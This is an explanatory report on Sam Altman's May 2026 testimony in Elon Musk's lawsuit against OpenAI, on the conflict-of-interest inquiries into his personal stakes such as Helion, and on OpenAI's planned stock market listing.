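# Sam Altman's testimony, his personal investments and OpenAI's planned stock market listing

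## How the trial, the share sale and the inquiries came together in May 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. In the same weeks Altman was defending himself in federal court in Oakland, California, against Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused him of betraying its charitable purpose. Altman also owned stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI or hoped to, and Republican officials had begun to ask whether he was using his job to increase their value.

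These events came together within five days. On Friday 8 May James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI guards against conflicts of interest. The committee posted the letter on its website the following Monday, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. On Tuesday 12 May Altman took the witness stand. The same day Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine colleagues from other states wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share offerings, asking it to vet OpenAI's filings carefully, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) records. Semafor covered the trial, the planned IPO and the Republican inquiries in one story.

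Much of the scrutiny goes back to a Wall Street Journal article of 16 April, in which Berber Jin and Kate Clark described Altman's efforts to have OpenAI back companies in which he had invested. Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026) report in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* that Comer and the attorneys general both relied on the Journal's reporting. Their letters are therefore responses to the same journalism, not the results of separate investigations. Comer, writing for the House Oversight Committee (2026), also cited evidence from the trial that week that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Wieder reported in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that Musk had already accused Altman in the lawsuit of steering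 OpenAI towards deals with companies he partly owned, including the nuclear fusion company Helion.

### Who owns OpenAI, and where the $852 billion came from

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because its leaders wanted far more money than they thought donors would give. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. This is a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

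The Foundation owns a minority of the company but controls it, because it appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the outset, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. In court, Musk's lawyers disputed that the nonprofit has much control in practice (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

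Press reports from the trial often valued OpenAI at $852 billion. That figure came from a private funding round and was inferred from the price investors paid for part of the company. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that investors had committed $122 billion, which put the company's "post-money" valuation at $852 billion. A post-money valuation includes the new capital, so the investors had valued the existing business at $730 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

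OpenAI had agreed this price with investors, some of whom, such as Amazon and Nvidia, also sell it computing power or chips. Its shares had not traded on a stock exchange, where the price might have been higher or lower. The $1 trillion valuation that journalists gave for the IPO that spring was a forecast.

The reported ownership shares have changed little since October 2025. In June 2026, *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* put the nonprofit's share at roughly 25%, worth more than $200 billion. Microsoft still listed its stake as 27% in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, on the Polish site CentrumXP. This is a little odd, because investors who pay $122 billion for new shares in an $852 billion company end up with about 14% of it, which would reduce an existing 26% stake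 to about 22%. Perhaps the published figures leave out money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

CentrumXP puts Microsoft's stake at $135 billion, which is 27% of the $500 billion valuation implied by the October 2025 restructuring. At the March 2026 price, the same 27% would be worth about $230 billion.

### A chief executive without shares

Founders who run their technology companies usually have most of their wealth in company shares. Brockman, for example, testified that his OpenAI holdings were worth nearly $30 billion. Altman, however, holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman's Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026), Forbes estimated his net worth at about $3.5 billion in May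 2026 and traced all of it to his stakes in hundreds of other companies.

*The big questions looming over OpenAI's trillion-dollar IPO* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Altman clarified in court that he has an indirect, passive stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once led. The arrangement might also change. OpenAI's board had discussed giving him shares as early as September 2024 but had made no decision, its chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement reported in Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

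Altman had explained his lack of shares as a safeguard, because the nonprofit's board needed a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company. A director who owns nothing in the for-profit has less reason to put its profits ahead of the mission. But the attorneys general wrote that because Altman has no direct equity, his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's own performance. Both points can be true, since the arrangement removes one temptation but leaves him with relatively more to gain from the companies he does own.

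A hypothetical example shows how that could work. Suppose Ann runs a company called Northfield but owns no shares in it. She owns 10% of a battery maker worth $1 billion, so her stake is worth $100 million. Northfield now considers investing $150 million in the battery maker, at a price that values its existing shares at $3 billion. If the deal goes through, Ann's stake will be worth $300 million on paper, although she has done nothing to improve the battery maker. She receives that gain in cash only if she finds a buyer at the new price. If the battery maker later proves to be worth no more than before, Northfield's shareholders bear the loss on its investment, and Ann doesn't share in it because she owns no Northfield stock.

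Ann has a *conflict of interest* because she decides for an organisation and could gain personally from the decision. The conflict begins when Northfield starts to consider the deal, even if she is honest and the deal is a good one. The investment would be a *related-party transaction*, a deal between a company and its insiders, its large owners or businesses they have an interest in. Such deals are common and often lawful if the company discloses them and people without a stake approve them.

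The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is *recusal*, which means that Ann steps out of the decision. But if she proposed the investment, persuaded her staff to accept the $3 billion price and then left the room for the vote, some people would say she had recused herself and others that she had done so too late for it to matter. The same disagreement arises over Helion. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI, while Comer cited reporting that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment in Helion.

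*Self-dealing*, which means using a position of trust in an organisation to benefit oneself, is a much more serious charge than a conflict of interest. The ten attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", in a passage quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. No court or regulator had made such a finding. But hardly anyone disputes that Altman has conflicts of interest, because they follow from what he owns and what OpenAI buys.

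The planned IPO matters here because OpenAI would have to publish an S-1, the SEC filing in which a US company discloses its finances, its risks and its insiders' conflicts of interest. A company may first submit a confidential draft for the SEC to review, but it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before the "road show", when it and its bankers pitch the shares to investors. Nolan expected the S-1 to settle what Altman owns in OpenAI and what the company pays him. In May 2026 OpenAI had not published an S-1, so the committee and the attorneys general were asking about deals that outsiders knew mainly from leaks, news reports and trial exhibits.

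### What Musk wanted from the court

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. He has since merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. By the time Altman testified, Musk was pressing two civil claims, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). One was breach of charitable trust, which occurs when people in charge of assets given for a charitable purpose use them for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also sued Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach.

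News reports often described the money at stake as $150 billion in damages, though the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) called the sum unspecified. Musk wanted the defendants to "disgorge", or hand over, up to $150 billion in gains they should not have had, and he wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to unwind the for-profit company. That last request was the most dangerous for the IPO, since it would have undone the company whose shares OpenAI meant to sell.

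OpenAI answered that Musk had known about and supported the plan for a for-profit company, had wanted to control the company himself, and was now trying to damage a competitor. The case went before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and an advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge but does not bind her.

Suspicion about Altman's investments predates the trial. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. According to the Journal, some of the directors who fired him had worried about how little they knew of his personal investments, and felt that without disclosure they could not tell how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. But Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing,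 and described a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to the board's oversight. The new board said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers. It never published the details, and Comer's request in May 2026 largely sought them.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 16 April: The Wall Street Journal publishes Jin and Clark's article on Altman's investments.
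- 8 May: Comer writes to Altman and sets a deadline of 22 May.
- 11 May: The House committee posts the letter. Taylor, the board's chair, defends Altman in court.
- 12 May: Altman testifies. Ten attorneys general write to the SEC.
- 14 May: The date set for closing arguments in Musk's case, with a decision possible the following week.
- 8 June: OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026).
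- 11 June: News breaks of that 42-state investigation. It concerns users' data, advertising and the treatment of minors, and is separate from the letter about Altman's investments.
- 25 June: The New York Times reports that OpenAI is leaning towards putting the IPO off until 2027.
- 20 August: News emerges that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth holds, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported.
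- 11 September: Altman rules out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune and gives AI safety as the reason, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.
- Early December: OpenAI remains a private company.

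## Testimony about Altman's honesty, and what the court decided

Musk's case depended on promises that he said Altman and Brockman had made to him in OpenAI's first years, but there was little written record of them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the main exchange. In 2015 Altman asked Musk by text message to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. A few weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely. These messages record what Altman said he intended in 2015, but the evidence on whether he also promised that OpenAI would never become a for-profit business came largely from his and Musk's testimony.

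Judge Gonzalez Rogers said in the second week that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), which quoted her, found no smoking-gun document in the evidence up to then. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from people who had worked with him at OpenAI and older complaints from his career as an executive and investor, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

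By then Musk had given up the claims that depended most directly on proving a lie. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) lists four claims remaining in October 2025: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. To prove fraud, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant knowingly said something false. The other two claims had no such requirement. Jurors could therefore weigh Altman's honesty in deciding whether to believe him, but nobody asked them to rule on it.

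### Mira Murati and the deployment safety board

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly became chief executive when the board fired Altman in November 2023. On Wednesday 6 May, jurors watched her video deposition, which is sworn testimony recorded before a trial. Bensinger and Babu, reporting for Reuters, quoted her as saying her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Under questioning, she also agreed that he had pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job.

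Murati's most specific example concerned one of OpenAI's GPT models. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews new models before OpenAI releases them. She then spoke to Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". AI Directory adds that she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

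Murati's testimony was a little narrower than Shopifreaks and AI Directory reported. Both wrote that she had testified that Altman "lied" to her about the review, but the lawyer questioning her had asked about her understanding of one statement. Altman might have known that the lawyers had not said what he told her, or he might have misunderstood them or passed on a garbled version. Still, this is the trial's most useful testimony about his honesty, because it concerns a particular statement on a matter of some importance, and Murati checked it at the time with the one person who could confirm it. Most of the other testimony consists of general judgements about Altman's character.

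Jurors learned little about whether the model was dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, Law360 reported, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

News reports disagree about whom Murati accused of "creating chaos". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she recalled Musk doing so among OpenAI's top executives. Bensinger and Babu, who reported on the deposition on the day the court played it, attributed the phrase to her description of Altman. Their version is much more likely to be right, because it matches the rest of her testimony about Altman, and Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, more than five years before Altman's firing.

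Murati criticized Altman but said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that after the firing she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She thought OpenAI was then "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", according to an article from The Verge that techyes.pages.dev reproduced. This matters for the inquiries into Altman's investments because she was not complaining about how he made money.

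Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she left OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI's troubles could help her hire people and win customers. But she was testifying about a former employer in somebody else's lawsuit, and some of her testimony favoured Altman, which makes the rest harder to dismiss as a competitor's attack.

### Ilya Sutskever and the directors who fired Altman

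Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist for several years, testified on Monday 11 May, apparently in person. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that he confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023. In it he said Altman set his executives against one another and showed a "consistent pattern of lying", which he said was costing the company trust and productivity. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted.

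Sutskever, who was a director, helped to remove Altman but within days signed a letter calling for his return. He said in court that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason would apply whether or not the memo was accurate, so his reversal is weak evidence of what he thought of Altman's honesty. Likewise, when he confirmed in 2026 that he had written the memo, he was confirming what he believed in 2023.

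He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so he has a competitor's motive. But some of his testimony hurt Musk. He said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, and that Musk's later push for a controlling stake in OpenAI "just felt aggressive to me".

Two other former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the firing. The court played Toner's testimony on video the week before Altman appeared. She said that behind the decision was a pattern of problems with "his honesty and candor" and resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Both women had reason to defend the decision, because they had lost their board seats over it and many people in the industry had ridiculed it. But they also knew better than almost anyone what the board had been told.

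Jurors heard similar complaints from several former insiders, but these accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever's worries started the directors' discussions, and his memo went to the board that then acted on it. Toner also testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to automated-website.pages.dev's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of The Verge's reporting. If that summary is accurate, the directors' view of Altman rested heavily on two executives, both of whom the jury also heard directly.

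According to the same summary, Murati privately supported the board's first decision while discussing with Altman how he might come back. This is in some tension with her testimony that she wanted him to remain. In a text exchange from those days that became a popular joke online, Altman asked her whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign over Altman's firing. They may have trusted him, feared for the value of their shares, or thought the board had handled the matter badly. The letter is evidence that the board lacked support inside the company, but much weaker evidence about whether Altman had told the directors the truth, since few signers could have known.

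### What Altman and his board's chair said in reply

Altman testified in person on Tuesday 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so." Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman said. He said that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

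These answers are hard to weigh because an honest person and a dishonest one would probably both give them. A reply to particular accusations, such as Altman's account of what the lawyers had told him about the safety board, would have been more informative. Neither Bloomberg's report of his testimony nor Ortutay and O'Brien's includes such a reply.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, had testified the day before that Altman had been forthright about his outside interests. Taylor became chair when Altman returned in November 2023, so he could speak from experience about the period after the firing. Murati, Sutskever and the two ousted directors were mostly describing the period before it. Altman may have been open with the present board even if he misled the old one.

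Taylor's interest is as clear as Murati's. He chairs the board of a company that was a defendant in the case and was preparing to sell shares. He also oversees Altman, so admitting that Altman had kept things from him would have reflected badly on his own work. And he could judge only the disclosures he knew about.

Neither side called everyone with a grievance against Altman to testify. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in the case accusing him of lying to staff about how much he knew of the company's exit agreements, which required departing employees to promise never to disparage OpenAI. The brief covers a different episode from his firing, but it was a submission to the judge rather than testimony, so lawyers could not question its claims in front of the jury.

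### OpenAI's case against Musk

OpenAI's lawyers wanted jurors to see the dispute as one about control. Altman testified that in 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk insisted on complete control of it. According to Altman, Musk said he needed control only at the beginning but would not commit to that in a contract. Altman recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". He also testified that Musk repeatedly tried to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI.

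This history mattered to the legal claims as well as to Musk's reputation. If Musk would accept a for-profit OpenAI as long as he ran it, it is harder to believe that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a pure nonprofit. Sutskever's testimony supported Altman's account of the push for control. In her closing argument on 14 May, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that no document or other witness corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She said Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations.

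Eddy overstated this. Molo had confronted Brockman with an entry from the journal Brockman kept in OpenAI's early days, which said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The entry doesn't establish a legal promise, but it suggests that one of the defendants felt at the time that they owed Musk something.

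OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued to help his own company, xAI. In 2025 he had made an unsolicited offer of about $97 billion for control of OpenAI, and OpenAI had countersued in April of that year (OpenAI, 2025). AI Law Wiki reports that Musk accepted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique known as distillation. With the jury out, the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was objecting to a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company in the same field.

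Former colleagues also criticized Musk, telling jurors that he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

None of this does much to show whether Altman is honest. Musk could have sued out of rivalry and still have been right about him. Molo tried to make the case depend on Altman alone, telling jurors that if they could not trust him, the defendants "cannot win". That was legally wrong, as the jury's decision soon showed.

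### How the jury reached its verdict

The nine advisory jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. While they were out, Gonzalez Rogers started a hearing on what Musk should receive if he won. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, explained for about an hour how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. At 10:23 a court official handed Gonzalez Rogers a note, and she announced that the jurors had reached a verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

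The jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. US law sets a time limit, called a statute of limitations, for bringing most kinds of claim. The period can start when the wrong happens or, in some cases, when the plaintiff discovers it or should have done so. A claim brought after the limit fails, however strong it might otherwise be.

Many reports, including Fortune's, mentioned only a three-year limit. According to FindLaw, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. He first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, but withdrew that case and filed the federal one on 5 August 2024. Counting back from the federal filing gives a different cut-off for each claim.

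| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The founders discuss a for-profit company. Musk's direct donations stop. |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board. |
| 2019 | OpenAI sets up its for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft begins to invest. |
| 2020 | Musk stops paying rent on OpenAI's offices. |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust (three years before filing)** |
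| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment (two years before filing)** |
| Late 2022 | Musk says he realised that OpenAI had broken its promises. |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion. Musk launches xAI. |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit. |

OpenAI argued that the time limits for suing had begun to run by 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. On that view, Musk had until 2022 to sue for breach of charitable trust and until 2021 to sue for unjust enrichment, and he missed both deadlines by two years or more. Both claims would still have been late if the court had used the date of the state lawsuit, which was about five months earlier.

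Musk argued that the time limit for suing began later. The original for-profit subsidiary had capped investors' returns. He argued that the breach was not complete until the $10 billion Microsoft deal removed those caps, or at least that he was not aware of it until then. He testified that the size of the planned investment made him realise Microsoft must expect a large financial return. If the time limit ran from late 2022, he filed both claims in time, although he filed the unjust enrichment claim only a few months before its deadline.

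The case therefore depended on when the breach took place or when Musk knew about it, and the jury accepted OpenAI's account. Before the trial, OpenAI had twice asked the judge to dismiss the claims as filed too late. She refused both times, the Daily Journal reported, because the two sides gave different accounts of the facts and she thought a jury should choose between them.

The jury was advisory, so the case formally ended only when the judge acted on its verdict, which she did at once. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one accusing Microsoft of aiding the breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she would follow her oral decision with a short written ruling.

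### What nobody decided

The jury answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, both about the time limits, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

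A defendant who wins on a time limit is not liable, but the court has not found that he did nothing wrong. Some coverage blurred this distinction. MLex's summary says the jury recorded that OpenAI and its executives "did not breach" the trust, and Law360's article opens by saying that the jury "cleared" them of the allegation. Both then explain that the claims were brought too late.

Both sides overstated the result. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that only the date was in doubt. The jury had made no finding about theft or Musk's motives.

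The jurors rejected Musk's account of the timing, or at least thought he should have understood the situation sooner. The verdict therefore bears on Musk's credibility, if anyone's. The jurors could have reached it whether or not they believed what Murati and Sutskever said about Altman.

### Has Musk appealed?

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". His lawyer Marc Toberoff gave reporters a one-word summary of the plan, "appeal". Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only that Musk announced an appeal, not that he had filed one.

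Musk promised to appeal, but published reports up to early December 2026 apparently mention no notice of appeal in this case. He did file one in another lawsuit that he lost, in which Twitter shareholders accused him of defrauding them (Law360, *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*).

Musk may not have given up on an appeal, despite the lack of a filing. In federal court, a losing party usually has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, counted from the formal entry of judgment rather than the judge's remarks in the courtroom. The court can also delay judgment until it has dealt with the remaining parts of a case, and OpenAI had counterclaims. Without the court's docket, it is hard to say whether Musk's deadline has passed.

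Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. Appeals courts readily correct mistakes of law but are reluctant to disturb findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much after the verdict, according to Fortune. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that successful challenges of this kind are very rare. Molo compared the verdict to battles the Americans lost before winning their war of independence, PBS reported. If Musk won the appeal, the case would probably return to the trial court to decide the questions the jury had skipped.

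### What the testimony is worth to an investor

There is no verdict on Altman's honesty, so someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI shares has to judge the testimony directly. It is stronger evidence than anonymous quotations in a newspaper because the witnesses worked closely with Altman, risked prosecution if they lied, and could be questioned by lawyers for the other side. Sutskever's memo also dates from 2023, before the lawsuit, so he cannot have written it to help Musk win.

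Trial testimony is not a fair sample of what people think of Altman. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for former colleagues who had fallen out with Altman and to emphasise the worst of what they said, while OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite incentive. People with mixed or mild opinions are of little use to either side, so the jury probably heard less from them than an investor would like.

The evidence is also old. Most of it concerns the months before November 2023, when OpenAI was much smaller and had a different board. Altman may have become more careful since then, or the directors who challenged him may just have left. The trial produced little evidence to help an outsider choose between these explanations.

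Murati's and Sutskever's complaints were about management, and they don't establish that Altman used OpenAI to enrich himself. An executive can tell two colleagues opposite things about a product launch and still report his investments scrupulously. The evidence about Altman's stakes in particular companies, such as Helion, came from other testimony and exhibits.

The complaints that Altman was not candid with the board matter more to an investor than those about feuding executives, because directors can police a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and they depend on the executive for much of that information. Toner's testimony is a reason to want written disclosures and independent checks at OpenAI instead of informal assurances. Taylor's testimony is some evidence that disclosure has improved, but an investor would want to see the records behind it.

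## The Helion fusion deal

OpenAI's directors knew that Altman owned a stake in Helion Energy when they considered doing business with it, so Helion is a useful test of whether disclosure and recusal are enough to deal with a conflict of interest. It is also his largest holding among the companies that have dealt with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a document that Musk's lawyers showed in court valued the stake at $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, more than twice the next largest.

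### What Helion sells, and why its value is hard to check

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join at extreme temperatures and release energy. Existing nuclear power stations split heavy nuclei instead. Fusion could produce a lot of power with much less radioactive waste, but no company has yet built a commercial fusion plant, as Stenlund noted in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026).

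The best-known fusion design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold hot gas in place. Helion's machines work in pulses and use what Nuclear Engineering International calls a field-reversed configuration. The machine forms rings of plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose, and squeezes them with magnets until some of the nuclei fuse. The plasma then pushes back against the magnetic field. Helion wants to convert that push directly into electricity, without boiling water to drive a turbine.

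Helion has no revenue. In 2023, however, it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028 and to develop a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor, as Mathur reported in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026).

Investors can value an ordinary company from its sales and profits. To value Helion, they have to guess how likely its technology is to work and how much the company would be worth if it did. Suppose an investor thinks a working Helion would be worth $200 billion (a made-up figure). She should value it at $5.4 billion today if she gives it a 2.7% chance of success, or $35 billion if she gives it a 17.5% chance. Either guess would be hard to disprove, so a small group of optimistic buyers can set a very high price.

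### From the first investment to the 2024 agreement

Altman was running Y Combinator in 2014 when Helion's founders joined its startup programme, according to Energy Connects' *Altman’s $3.7 Billion Fusion Startup Leaves Scientists Puzzled*. He testified that he was friends with the founders and first invested in 2015, though the Wall Street Journal reports that he became a shareholder in 2014. He became Helion's chairman in 2015. In 2021, when he was also chief executive of OpenAI, he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round. Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026) describes this as his largest personal investment.

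In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. Reuters reported that he testified he had vouched for it as a good deal.

Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, testified on 6 May that the idea of a large energy supply agreement with Helion came "super out of left field" and was a "major bet on a speculative technology", according to Local News Matters (2026). She said it stood out from the other deals the board had considered and gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. But Altman and Brockman had both disclosed their financial interests in Helion to the board and did not vote on approval.

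Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk and has worked for three of his companies. She had also failed to disclose a conflict of her own. While she was a director of OpenAI, she and Musk agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. Still, her account of the disclosure and the abstention helps Altman, and she had little reason to invent it. Her doubts about the technology were reasonable, since Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale.

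Zilis left the board before OpenAI and Helion signed their agreement in 2024, so her testimony bears on how the idea reached the directors, not on the final terms, which have never become public. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that the agreement would allow OpenAI to buy energy if Helion's technology works. GeekWire reports that Altman called it "a way for us to have the opportunity to do that in the future" and said OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a polemical article that draws on the Journal's reporting, calls the agreement non-binding.

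These accounts suggest that OpenAI received something close to an option, a right to buy without an obligation to do so. Such an option costs OpenAI little if Helion fails, but it could be valuable to Helion immediately, because a startup with no revenue can tell investors that one of the world's largest users of computing power wants its product.

Altman and Helion both declined to reveal the size of his stake when Bloomberg asked in July 2024. Altman said only that he was "confident in the research". Few outsiders could have known how much he stood to gain until the size of his stake came out in the trial almost two years later.

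### The reported $500 million proposal

According to the Journal's April 2026 article, Altman later wanted OpenAI to go much further and buy part of Helion. He proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round of up to $1 billion, according to Business Today's summary. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had missed its target of generating net electricity in 2024 with its prototype, Polaris.

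OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages could end up as evidence in court. The House Oversight Committee quoted this account in its letter to Altman.

The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the testimony about the 2022 request. The employees may have stayed silent because they thought the deal improper, or just out of caution because Musk was already suing their employer. Either way, their silence was bad for the decision, because whoever has to approve a $500 million investment is less likely to hear doubts that people won't write down.

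Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank had its own reasons to like energy companies, but it was also negotiating with Altman over the OpenAI investment.

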